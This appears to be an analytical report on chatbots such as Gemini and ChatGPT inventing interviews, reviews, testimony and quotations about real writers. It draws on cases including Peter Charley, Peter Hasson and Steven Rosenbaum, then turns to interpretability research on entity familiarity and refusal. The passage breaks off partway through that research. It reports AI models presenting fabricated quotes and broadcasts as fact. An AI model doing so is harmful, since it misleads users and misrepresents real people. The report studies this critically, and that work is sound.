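# Interviews, broadcasts and reviews that AI chatbots invent about real authors

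## An author asks Gemini about his own book

Some of what AI chatbots such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT present as fact is false. One recurring error is to answer a question about a real author or book by describing an interview, radio appearance, webinar or review that never existed, often quoting sentences the author never spoke. Most people call such errors hallucinations. Some researchers prefer *confabulation*, a term from neurology for how patients with certain memory disorders fill a gap with a false recollection, without intending to deceive anyone. The second term fits better because a chatbot that generates an interview isn't misperceiving anything. In this report, it means a false, specific statement that a model presents as known fact.

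Interviews lend themselves to this. Authors do give them when a book comes out, they follow a familiar pattern of question and answer, and hardly any reader could say offhand whether a particular one took place. The author could, which makes a writer who asks a chatbot about his own book an unusually good witness. (The scams that Writer Beware, a blog about fraud against authors, described in 2026 are a separate matter: there, people use AI to write fake invitations from real festivals and radio shows and then ask the author for a fee.)

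### The exchange

Peter Charley is an Australian journalist and television producer. He was executive producer of *Lateline*, an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) news programme, and later joined Al Jazeera's investigative unit, where he made an undercover series about the American gun lobby and the Australian party One Nation. His second book, *The Truth Illusion*, came out in spring 2026; one bookseller gave the publication date as 30 March. It examines deliberate disinformation by governments and corporations in America. According to the publisher's description, Charley argues that political and corporate interests now need to feed public confusion to survive.

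The day before the book's release, its author asked Gemini to find early reviews. Charley (2026) described what followed in an account published on the University of Technology Sydney website on 9 April.

Gemini first returned an overview of the book, summarizing its central thesis as the claim that disinformation had gone beyond ordinary political spin and become "a structural necessity for power". The overview also included a reference to "industry buzz" about the release and a list of key themes, among them a "Confusion Industry" that serves as a tool of government, deception as a condition of survival, and the erosion of "seeing is believing". Charley wrote that Gemini had grasped the essence of the book. He had asked for reviews, but he does not mention any actual review in the answer.

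Gemini then invented quotations from two interviews that Charley never gave. In one, a journalist asked whether there was a way back to a shared reality, and Charley replied that people had become addicted to lies that confirm their biases and would need "a kind of national detox". In the other, a second journalist asked whether he really believed that lying had become a "survival tactic". He called it "a mechanical reality for certain power structures" and pointed to the arms lobbyists, fringe political parties and corporate giants he had investigated.

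He then asked when the interviews had happened and who had conducted them. Gemini's replies described an "extensive interview" on ABC Radio National "just days ago". They listed him as a guest on two of the network's programmes, *The Bookshelf* and *Rear Vision*, where he had supposedly argued that certain political entities in the United States and Australia had reached a "point of no return". They also listed an appearance on Al Jazeera's *The Listening Post* and a webinar hosted by his publisher, De Gruyter, on the sociological impact of "alternative facts". Charley had not appeared on any of the three programmes, and he writes that the webinar never took place.

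Finally, he told Gemini that he was the author and had made no such appearances, and asked why its output had included them. The reply contained an apology and attributed the mistake to "a phenomenon in AI called hallucination". This explanation was generated by the same process as the invented interviews, so it deserves about as much trust as they do.

By Charley's account, Gemini produced the invented quotations before he asked anything about interviews, so his pressing for details did not cause the initial error. He had asked for reviews, and Gemini gave him conversations with journalists instead. At first it gave no names, dates or employers for the two interviewers. His later questions assumed the interviews were real, and Gemini's replies added three named programmes, two broadcasters, a webinar, a rough date and new opinions he had supposedly expressed on air.

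### How close the inventions came to the truth

Charley says that the made-up answers were close to views he holds. They also resembled his career. The invented Charley said he had investigated an arms lobby, a fringe party and a corporate giant, which is a passable summary of the real Charley's best-known work. The undercover series had followed One Nation officials to Washington, where they met the National Rifle Association and representatives of Koch Industries, a large American conglomerate.

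Other phrases have equally obvious parallels. "Addicted to the lies" echoes the book's subtitle, *How America's Addiction to Lies is Eating the Nation Alive*. The invented appeal to believe our own eyes again resembles the "seeing is believing" theme Gemini had just listed, and "survival tactic" resembles two other items on that list. "Alternative facts" appears in the publisher's description and is a library keyword for Al Jazeera's *The Truth Illusion* (2022), a television documentary among Charley's credits that has the same title as the book. The documentary won an award for factual television that November, according to *Speaking Truth To Power*, the website of Al Jazeera's own investigative unit.

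The venues were also real, and most of them suited the book. *The Listening Post* examines how the media cover world politics, according to *Richard Gizbert*, Al Jazeera's profile of its host, so an Al Jazeera producer with a book on disinformation would be a natural guest. ABC's *Rear Vision*, which looks at the history behind current news, would also suit him. ABC's *The Bookshelf* would not, because it reviews new fiction and Charley's book is non-fiction. Its name sounds right for an author interview, so only someone who knew more about the programme than its title would notice the mistake.

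These matches show why plausibility is a poor test of whether a quotation is real, though none of them shows where Gemini's words came from. A reader who knew Charley's work would have found the quotations more convincing than a stranger would, because they agreed with everything else he had written and broadcast. Quotations that resemble his views can still do harm. The second has Charley declaring that the entire business model of certain companies and parties depends on a false version of reality. He may think something like that, but he had not said it to a reporter, and an investigative journalist has reason to care about the exact wording of his accusations.

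### How a chatbot writes an answer

The program underneath a chatbot is a language model. Given a stretch of text, it calculates a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. If the fragments of an answer are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each fragment:

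P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. Suppose the text so far has a journalist asking Charley whether there is a way back to a shared reality, followed by an opening quotation mark. The most likely continuation is an articulate answer in the voice of a man who writes about disinformation, whether or not the journalist exists. This basic procedure doesn't require the software to look for a recording before it finishes the quote.

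The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, engineers run the model over a huge amount of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, so that its predictions better match the text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Given a request for book reviews, it might write more requests. The second stage, post-training, teaches the model to answer requests. Developers show it examples of good replies, have people or other programs score its attempts, and adjust the weights to favour replies that score well. This stage also affects how readily a model declines to answer, so asking for reviews that don't exist yet is partly a test of post-training.

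After training, the model keeps its weights but has no copy of the original texts to consult. *Recall from weights* is what it can state using the weights alone. The model usually recalls a fact accurately if thousands of documents repeated it. If a fact appeared only a handful of times, the model may recall part of it, get it wrong, or produce something that only resembles it. Recall also has a cut-off date, because the training text ends months before the model is released to the public.

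Many chatbots can also search the web. The model generates a query, and other software fetches pages and adds their text to the prompt. The model still writes its answer by predicting the next word. Searching lets the chatbot use information published after its training cut-off date, and it gives the user links to check.

Gemini could have produced its good summary of Charley's book by searching the web, by recalling its training text, or by guessing from the cover. Charley mentions no links or other sign of a search, and the answers he quotes don't settle the question. The publisher's description, which says much the same thing as the summary, was on booksellers' sites. The documentary with the same title was four years old, old enough for training text to have covered it. The title and subtitle also give away most of the argument, and the summary as Charley reports it is general. *The Truth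 Illusion* has twenty chapters, with titles such as "The China Virus", "Big Pharma" and "A Good Guy with a Gun", but none of the five themes he quotes is a chapter title. The closest chapter title is "Synthetic Reality", which may match the theme about seeing and believing.

The claim that the interview took place "just days ago" is different, because a model's training data cannot include text written after it was trained. Gemini must have either drawn on a page it had just fetched in a search or made the claim up. No accurate page could have reported an interview that Charley never gave, but Gemini might conceivably have fetched a page about another guest and mistakenly attributed the interview to Charley. One could check this with a transcript and a list of links.

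### One exchange, told by one side

Charley wrote a short commentary and did not set out to run a test, so some missing details are to be expected. He doesn't say which version of Gemini he used, and versions can differ in how often they confabulate. He also doesn't give the wording of his first request or reproduce the transcript. Without the transcript, readers can't tell whether he typed anything between the summary and the first invented quotation. If he did, perhaps casually asking what the author had been saying lately, the invention would look less spontaneous than it does in his account.

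He also doesn't report asking a second time. Chatbots normally pick each word with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. We can't tell from one exchange whether Gemini would invent interviews for Charley nine times in ten or once in a thousand. Published accounts also overrepresent invented answers, because an author who is correctly told that his book has no reviews yet has little reason to write an article about it.

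Charley's evidence on the central point is very strong, though, because a person knows whether he went on the radio last week. An outside fact-checker searching schedules and recordings could only have reported finding no evidence of the appearances, while Charley could say that they never happened. His account therefore establishes that, at least once in spring 2026, a widely used commercial chatbot invented detailed appearances for a published author with a long public record.

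He concludes that AI most certainly cannot be trusted to tell the truth. That claim is broader than the exchange supports, since it began with a summary he considered accurate. The exchange better supports a narrower and arguably more worrying conclusion, that nothing he describes in the answers showed where the accurate part stopped. Gemini presented the book's thesis and the Radio National interview with the same confidence.

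### Kinds of false statement

Charley calls all of it made up, which is fair, but Gemini's answers contained several sorts of falsehood, and they call for different checks.

The two exchanges with journalists contain fabricated quotations, which put words in quotation marks that the named person never said or wrote. A misattributed quotation credits real words to the wrong person, book or occasion. Gemini would have misattributed a quotation if it had taken a sentence from Charley's first book, *How to Sell a Massacre*, and presented it as something he told *Rear Vision*. Charley is the authority on what he has said, so he can tell that the quotations aren't his. But another commentator may once have prescribed a "national detox", and Gemini may have attributed the line to him. Charley doesn't report searching for the phrases. The distinction matters for identifying the cause, because only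 a misattributed quotation has to come from an existing source, either in the training text or on a page the model fetched.

An invented event can come with or without a quotation. Charley reports only the claim that the supposed appearance on *The Listening Post* happened, with no words quoted from it. A chatbot could also attribute false quotations to a real interview. These are harder to spot because a careful reader first checks whether the interview exists, and it does.

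Reported speech is the least noticeable of these. According to Gemini's answers, Charley argued on Radio National that political groups in two countries depended on a distorted reality. That might pass as a description of his opinions, but it was false as a report of what he told a particular programme in a particular week. A journalist or student who repeated it would be citing a broadcast that nobody can listen to.

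Readers can check a quotation by searching for its exact words. If the quotation is real but misattributed, the search should find the original source, provided it is online. If it is fabricated, the search will find nothing, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because many genuine radio interviews have no published transcript. For Charley's supposed week on Radio National, checking the list of recent episodes was quicker. *Rear Vision* is available as a podcast with more than three hundred episodes, and "just days ago" limits the search to the latest ones.

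## Other documented cases involving writers

Two years before Charley's exchange, Peter Hasson, a politics editor at Fox News Digital, asked Gemini about his own book, and Gemini invented press coverage of it. Hasson published the wording of the question that prompted most of the inventions, which makes his case easier to analyze.

### Reviews that nobody wrote

Hasson's *The Manipulators* (2020) accuses Google and other big technology companies of political bias against conservatives. On 25 February 2024, Hasson asked Gemini what the book was about. In *Google Gemini invented fake reviews smearing my book*, Hasson (2024) reports that Gemini's description said critics had faulted the book for lacking concrete evidence and relying on anecdotes. He couldn't remember any such criticism, so he asked, "Who has criticized the book for lacking concrete evidence, as you say?"

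Gemini's answer quoted four supposed reviews. According to the answer, Matthew Continetti had complained in the Washington Free Beacon of "cherry-picking examples", and Emily Bazelon in The New York Times Book Review of "unproven accusations". It also said that Emily Dreyfuss had found a "dearth of evidence" in Wired, and that Ben Smith had objected to "unsubstantiated claims" in The New York Times. The journalists are real, but Hasson says the reviews and quotations were all fake.

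An author's word is slightly less reliable about his reviews than about his interviews, because a review can appear without his knowledge. Hasson doesn't explain how he ruled out three of the four reviews. He had better evidence for the Free Beacon, which had published a real review by Charles Lehman calling the book "excellent" and "thoroughly-researched". Gemini's answer had the right publication but the wrong reviewer and the opposite verdict. Anyone who vaguely remembered that the Free Beacon had covered *The Manipulators* would have taken that memory as confirmation of Gemini's answer.

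When Hasson asked for links, Gemini replied that it did not have enough information "about that person" to help. He tried twice more and got the same text. A Google spokesperson apologized and told him that Gemini "may not always be accurate or reliable".

Hasson thought the fake reviews were "meant to discredit" his book. His suspicion was encouraged by the timing, since Google was under attack that week over Gemini's apparent politics, and by Gemini's first hostile sentence, which came in reply to a neutral question. The four reviews are weaker evidence of bias because he had asked for critics by then.

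Charley's case shows that Gemini's inventions don't have to be hostile. He too had written a combative book about political power, but the made-up interviews presented him as a thoughtful man sought after by respected programmes. This doesn't rule out bias. Charley's undercover series had targeted the political right, so a reader who thinks that Gemini leans left could say that it flattered one author and smeared the other, as expected. The exchanges also took place two years apart, and Gemini changed in that time. Neither man set out to run a fair test, which would put the same neutral question to one version about, say, fifty conservative and fifty progressive books of similar fame, several times each, and count the invented criticisms on both sides.

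The American journalist Matt Taibbi tried Gemini at about the same time as Hasson and described the result in Racket News. He asked about controversies involving Hillary Clinton, then Donald Trump, and got the same non-answer both times. He then asked about controversies involving himself, and the reply mentioned an inaccurate article from 2010, which he didn't remember. When he asked about it, the answer named a *Rolling Stone* piece, "The Great California Water Heist", and described a correction he had supposedly posted on his website. Neither the article nor the correction existed. Later answers included a crude passage about the noses of Nestlé executives, roughly in his style, and a report that some readers had found it antisemitic.

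Taibbi had asked for controversies, so it isn't surprising that the answers were unpleasant, whatever Gemini's politics. He also noticed that Gemini correctly quoted real critics of his book *Griftopia*, which would make the false parts easier to believe. Google sent him the same two-sentence statement it sent Hasson, which explained neither case.

### Prizes, testimony and podcasts

Many older inventions are flattering to their subjects. Herb Lin, who writes about cybersecurity, checked ChatGPT's account of his career line by line. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, he describes finding a 2018 article he never wrote and 2016 testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a committee he had never testified to. The testimony included a quoted phrase about the need to "recruit and retain a diverse workforce in cybersecurity", but a Google search for the phrase found nothing. Lin commented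 that he believed the views in the imaginary article and would happily have expressed them.

In 2023 the host of a Quartz podcast asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had won the Emerging Journalist Award from the National Press Club, and it also got his employer and university wrong. An Australian journalist at Startup Daily found that ChatGPT had falsely credited him with books about sea rescues and celebrity secrets. He had in fact edited several editions of a restaurant guide. ChatGPT correctly placed him on the founding team of Business Insider Australia but gave the wrong year for his departure.

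ChatGPT described Josh Bernoff, a business author, as a recognized expert in customer experience and digital transformation. In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, Bernoff denies being an expert in either and tries to trace the error. He had ghostwritten a book with "customer experience" in its subtitle and co-written an article based on it. He had written nothing on digital transformation, and he found only one blog post that mentioned him in connection with it. He also found 18 million web pages that mention both phrases. He thinks ChatGPT combined business jargon that often appears together. That is a reasonable guess, but he couldn't test it on the model, and it would fit almost any wrong answer made of common phrases.

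In May 2025 the German science fiction writer Cora Buhlert posted a chatbot's profile of her in *Robot Hallucinations* (Buhlert, 2025). Its "Media Appearances" section lists her as co-host of *The Dickheads Podcast* and producer of "her own show", the podcast *Postcards from a Dying World*. The profile cites File 770, a science fiction news site, after nearly every paragraph, including the one on podcasts. These citations make it look better researched than Gemini's account of Charley, but a reader would still have to check whether the File 770 page describes her as a host, a guest or neither.

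An invented transcript would be even closer to Charley's experience. A forum thread called *ChatGPT lies then gaslights reporter with fake transcript* describes a video in which ChatGPT invents a transcript of a podcast episode that its owner had not yet uploaded, then insists that he had uploaded it. If this is accurate, ChatGPT had no recording to work from. But the thread is one viewer's secondhand description, so it deserves much less weight than Lin's or Buhlert's own accounts.

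### Wrong facts about real books

Authors can't always be sure that a chatbot invented an interview or review, because they may have forgotten a short phone call with a reporter or never seen a notice in a small magazine. They can be certain when it invents a dedication to one of their books, because they wrote the real one and anyone with a copy can read it.

On 13 December 2025 the American science fiction novelist John Scalzi (2025) reported on his blog, Whatever, that several AI programs had given wrong answers when asked whom he had dedicated a book to. Most of the people in these cases tried only one chatbot, so Scalzi's result is useful in showing that the problem wasn't confined to one company's product. He concluded that people should trust AI to tell them the truth "not much at all", but his evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Reviewers rarely discuss dedications,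 so the right answer may have appeared in a model's training data only once or never, and failing on it doesn't show how the same programs would do on the plot of his most famous novel. The test does show that a program working from memory can fail a question that anyone holding the book could easily answer.

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a supplement with a summer reading list distributed by King Features, a company that supplies newspapers with ready-made articles. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and not checked the results, though the errors were easy to check. He said more than half of the books were fake (Fortune, 2025), and King Features fired him. The fake titles that 404 Media singled out included *Tidewater*, a family saga mixing magical realism with environmental activism, attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*,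 about a programmer who discovers a conscious AI, attributed to Andy Weir.

Those are plausible guesses at what Allende and Weir might write next, which probably helped them get past anyone who only glanced at the page. A quick search of a bookseller's website would have shown that the books don't exist, but readers might assume that a newspaper had already checked.

Chatbots also attribute real sentences to the wrong books. In 2024 a contributor to The New York Review of Books' *Bad Readers* posted a line about an "artificial nanny app" from *Playground*, a new novel by Richard Powers. Someone replied that ChatGPT had attributed it to *The Circle* by Dave Eggers. The contributor then typed the passage into ChatGPT himself. It named *Annie Bot* by Sierra Greer and explained how the line fitted the heroine's situation. Gemini gave *The Expanse* by James S. A. Corey as the "likely" source.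 All three wrong attributions were to real authors who write about technology or the future.

He tried ChatGPT again the next day. This time it replied that it couldn't find the exact quotation, and it offered two works on similar themes. If he had tried only on the second day, he would have received a fairly good answer and probably wouldn't have written the article.

Scalzi had already dealt with invented quotations before he tested the dedication. In August 2025 he came across a meme with his face and the words "The universe is a joke. A bad one." Versions had appeared in two Facebook communities with almost a million members combined. He hadn't written the line or posed for the pictures. He told Yair Rosenberg of The Atlantic that the quotation superficially resembled something he might say, but that he didn't agree with it. The blog post *AI vs Scalzi* reprints the passage from Rosenberg's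 article, "Don't Believe What AI Told You I Said".

Despite its title, the passage establishes only that the quotation was false. The claim that AI produced it rests on Scalzi's judgement. He wrote that the words and pictures were "pretty clearly" AI-generated, and told Rosenberg that "the whole vibe was off". In his later note about the interview, which Ground News carries as *Interviewed in The Atlantic about “AI” Slop*, he calls the quotation AI-generated without qualification. He may well be right, especially about the pictures, one of which looked nothing like him. But people were putting false quotations under photographs of famous writers long before chatbots existed, and a person could easily have written one sour line about the universe. Nobody traced the quotation to a program or a prompt, so it should be classed separately from Hasson's reviews, where the exchange itself shows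 where the words came from.

### Inventions that reached print

All the authors who asked a chatbot about themselves could keep the error from spreading. It spreads further when the person asking is writing about somebody else.

Caryl Westmore, who coaches authors on writing books with AI, described such a case in *ChatGPT Lied to Me!* (February 2025). For her book *Bust Writer's Block Forever*, she had asked ChatGPT for a real-life example of a creative woman in midlife who used Havening, a calming technique based on touch. She says ChatGPT named a British photographer and gave a quotation from *Women's Health UK* in which the photographer called Havening "a way of managing your mind". Westmore printed it on page 50 of the book.

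The photographer then sent Westmore a screenshot of the page with the message "Lies, lies, lies. I never said this." Westmore apologized, withdrew the book from Amazon, corrected it and put it back on sale. The request had called for a real woman of a certain age and occupation with experience of a little-known therapy, and ChatGPT's answer matched every detail. The photographer exists, so a quick search for her name would have been reassuring. Only she or the magazine could have shown that the quotation was false.

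The best-documented case of this kind is *The Future of Truth*, a book by the American media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum about what AI does to truth. It came out in May 2026 with a foreword by the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa. Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude in his research, writing and editing. Five days after publication, the New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked him where he had found a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

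The Times reviewed parts of the book and found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations. Its report, which also ran in the Miami Herald as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* (2026), is unusually good evidence because the Times contacted the people quoted, four of whom gave rather different answers.

Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, had supposedly written that an advanced language model is "like a mirror" that reflects our own morality back at us, but she told the Times that she "never said that". Rosenbaum had also attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, including the claim that emotions are "how we construct truth". Barrett replied that neither was in her book and that both were wrong. She avoids the word "truth" because it is a complicated concept in science, and she doesn't believe that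 there are emotional or social signals, only signals that the brain interprets as emotional or social. Unlike the statements invented for Charley and Lin, which they could have agreed with, Barrett's contradicted her own work, though few readers outside psychology would have noticed.

Rosenbaum's book quoted a real sentence from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, but wrongly credited it to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*. She had said it on the radio programme *Marketplace Tech* in 2023. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognized the phrase "a form of ideological supremacy" in a quotation attributed to him, but to his knowledge had never used the words that followed, about displacing truth as "a societal value". He thought those words would have been acceptable as a description of his work, without the quotation marks.

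How all this got into the book is less clear. In the week the story broke, Rosenbaum spoke of "a handful" of bad quotations and called their inclusion an accident. Wired then asked him, in *We Asked the ‘Future of Truth’ Author to Explain* (2026), whether he would paste a chatbot's answer into a document and edit it. He answered "Probably," but said he didn't remember whether he had done so in this book.

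By October, Rosenbaum had counted 26 quotations that failed checking, in a book with more than 400 citations, and had a theory about the cause. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives that count and suggests that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing because it could improve them. That would explain the McIntyre passage well, since its opening is genuine and its ending doubtful. It explains Barrett's less well, since she recognized nothing in either quotation, and it doesn't explain how Broussard's words were attributed to the wrong source. A record of his drafts and chats might show which program produced each sentence and in response to what request.

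The notes to a later podcast interview, *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), give a slightly different count of about 20 AI-fabricated quotations, which got past some 30 people who worked on the book. The two figures may measure different things, because a genuine sentence attributed to the wrong source would fail a check but is not a fabrication.

Rosenbaum's book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He says the early AI errors were easy to catch: web addresses that led nowhere, false reference numbers for academic papers, and quotations with no source. The ones that read smoothly survived, so a reader who finds no obvious nonsense in a finished book still knows little about whether its quotations are real. Rosenbaum paid for a page-by-page correction, published a revised edition, and texted Swisher to confirm her new quotation. Yet his October article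 includes a sentence he got by asking ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and he credits it to "ChatGPT, OpenAI", although the chatbot can't speak for OpenAI any more than it could for Swisher.

Journalists have made the same mistake with reports. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) learned in March 2026 that Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, had published invented quotations from eight commentators, supposedly taken from one of the magazine's issues. One of the eight wrote CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). She looked for her alleged remark about "immersive knowledge" in a podcast she co-hosts that is connected with the issue, but didn't find it there or anywhere else. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, directed her to another person's speech, which quoted her on a different subject.

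Menno van den Bos, the Dutch freelancer who first suspected the article, then checked Vandermeersch's newsletter and found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. Vandermeersch said he had worked from AI summaries of reports and should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR replied that there were no original statements to paraphrase. Vandermeersch's employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article over invented quotations the same year.

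The CJR article also mentions a book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin that appeared to contain quotations nobody had said. Some of its citations had "ChatGPT" in the web address, which suggests that whoever compiled them had followed links from the chatbot. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made up the quotations, because its links can lead to genuine pages.

In July 2026 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported that someone had used AI to write an entire biography of her. According to the opening of her article, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Books and Amazon Are Lousy With AI-Generated Books* (2026), she learned of the book when a new acquaintance texted to ask why she had never mentioned it, nearly a year after it went on sale. A longer passage in NextDraft's *Expanding the Bio Sphere* describes 90 pages of easily found facts padded with observations that could apply to anybody,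 "like a horoscope". The book also included a very long account of her elaborate coffee-making ritual, although Hill said her husband makes the coffee.

Hill knows her own kitchen, but her case is weaker evidence about chatbots than Westmore's, because an unknown person commissioned the biography and might have asked the program for colourful details without caring whether they were true. The same applies to earlier books of this kind. In 2024 the Press Herald described a batch of apparently AI-written biographies of Kara Swisher, one of which attributes to her the line "If you don't have any confidence, you can't possibly be confident." Swisher complained to Amazon's chief executive, and many of the books soon disappeared. At least half a dozen biographies of Joseph Lelyveld, a former executive editor of The New York Times, went on sale in the days after his death. In an article carried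 by the Deccan Herald, his brother Michael denied that Lelyveld had been a chain smoker, learned his trade in Cairo or reported from Vietnam.

### What the cases leave open

Together the cases leave no reasonable doubt that chatbots invent reviews, articles, testimony, prizes and quotations for real writers. Hasson, Taibbi, Lin and Westmore each named the chatbot and described an answer that they or the person quoted knew firsthand to be false. Their cases come from different years and began with different questions.

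How often it happens is another matter, and more cases of this kind wouldn't help much. The number that reach the public, C, depends on four things:

C = Q × p × d × w

Here Q is the number of questions people ask chatbots about writers, p is the share of answers that contain an invention, d is the chance that somebody notices it, and w is the chance that this person then publishes an account. Ten million questions would produce ten published cases if one answer in a thousand contained an invention and one invention in a thousand was noticed and published. They would also produce ten if one answer in ten contained an invention but only one invention in 100,000 was noticed and published. A reader therefore can't tell from the ten cases alone whether a chatbot is fairly reliable or very unreliable.

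Some inventions are also more likely to be noticed than others. Westmore's photographer complained because the quotation was in a published book. If Westmore had read the answer and moved on, neither woman would have known that it was false. Famous people have friends and readers who alert them, and Scalzi regularly searches for his own name. A little-known poet whose invented interview appears in a student's chat window will probably never hear about it. The count of documented cases also excludes correct answers.

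The existing counts are easy to misread. Van den Bos's count of 15 posts out of 53 covers only his own newsletter and reflects his habits as much as any program's error rate. If he had checked every quotation against the original report, the count could have been zero with the same software. Rosenbaum's count of 26 quotations has the same limitation, and it also leaves out the obvious errors that editors had already removed.

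These cases also can't be used to rank the chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini appear most often here, but they are also among the most widely used, and a chatbot with few users will generate few complaints however bad it is. Rosenbaum used both ChatGPT and Claude and hasn't established which one produced the false quotations. Hasson and Taibbi used a version of Gemini that Google has long since replaced, and ChatGPT gave a false source for the *Playground* quotation one day and an admission of failure the next.

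The people involved have attributed the false quotations to political bias, muddled jargon, over-eager editing and careless paraphrase. Each may be right about their own case, but they were explaining a single outcome after the fact, usually without a full record of what they had typed, and several explanations fit the same quotation equally well. Choosing between them takes an experiment in which someone asks the same model the same question many times and changes one thing, such as how well known the author is.

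## Names the model knows only slightly

Researchers can ask the same question about a well-known person and a lesser-known one. Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024, and traced part of how the model produced its answers. The questions were about athletes and research papers, but one of the wrong answers closely resembles Gemini's response to Charley.

### Declining is the starting point

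In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) first gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name that refers to no one in particular. They left out the formatting that marks a conversation with an assistant, and the model continued with "Pickleball". Sentences like that usually end with a sport, so naming one was a sensible guess. When the researchers asked the question as a chat user would, the model apologized and said it had found no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Post-training had changed how the model responded in its role as an assistant.

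The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret because each unit takes part in many unrelated computations. The team therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million components, called features, which are easier to label. One feature might respond to Texas and another to a particular rhyme. The researchers could then trace which features drive which others and propose a route from question to answer. They tested this route by turning groups of features up or down in the real model and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

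For Batkin, features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". The unfamiliar name activated a second group, for unknown names, which strengthened the first. Other features pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" group outweighed them.

When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, his name activated features specific to him. Those activated other features, which the team labelled "known entity" and "known answer". These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". So this model declines by default, and a familiar name turns that default off.

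The researchers tested this by turning up the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then named an apparently random sport, which on some attempts was chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of basketball.

The Anthropic researchers then asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model apologized and named nothing. Some of the features that had signalled a known answer for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the team reduced these features' activity enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

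In the Karpathy example, the name was familiar enough to weaken the default refusal, but the model could not produce a correct title. The paper it named instead suited him, much as *The Listening Post* suited Charley, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* presented this as an explanation of why models might give confident false answers about famous people but decline to answer about obscure ones. That may be right, but the evidence comes from a handful of hand-picked prompts. Lindsey and colleagues write that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from those. To get interesting effects, they had to push the features far above their normal levels. Contrary to one prediction, turning up the "unknown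 name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### How researchers found the familiarity signal

The idea that models have an internal signal for familiar names came from an earlier study of smaller models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, worked mainly with two versions of Gemma 2, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the models complete facts about each one. They classed a name as known to a model if it got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

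They then recorded the model's internal state at the last fragment of each name. A tool called a sparse autoencoder rewrites that state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. For each direction j, the researchers calculated how often it was active on known names and subtracted how often it was active on unknown ones:

s(j) = f(j, known) − f(j, unknown)

A direction active on 90 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. Reversing the subtraction finds directions that are more active on unknown names. The team calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs and ranked each direction by its lowest score, so that one that worked only for basketball players wouldn't rank highly.

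The best "unknown" direction responded to "Michael Joordan", to a film called *20 Angry Men* and to a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". It was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training cut-off. The best directions were in the middle layers of the network, so the model computes familiarity before it produces any of the answer.

To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the model's internal state by hand, a technique called steering:

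new state = old state + α × direction

Researchers asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the model's "unknown" signal made it decline to answer almost every time, and blocking that signal made it decline much less often. Boosting the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly. When asked about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, the unaltered model declined to answer, but it invented facts about him when the "known" signal was boosted. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

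Ferrando and colleagues found these directions with tools trained on Gemma before post-training, yet the directions changed how often the finished chatbot declined to answer. They suggest that post-training made use of an existing familiarity signal. This would explain why the signal concerns names in general, and why a model can treat a name as familiar even when it cannot answer the question about it.

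The study's researchers wanted two clearly different groups, so they discarded every name that fell between known and unknown. Those names matter most for this report. They would have included any writer about whom a model can get one fact right and the rest wrong.

### Familiarity comes in degrees

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, July 2026) included those middle cases again. Brzezinka sorted 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians into ten equal groups by Polish Wikipedia page views and added 240 invented names. He asked twelve models who or what each name referred to. Before any answer appeared, he measured how familiar the name looked from the model's internal state.

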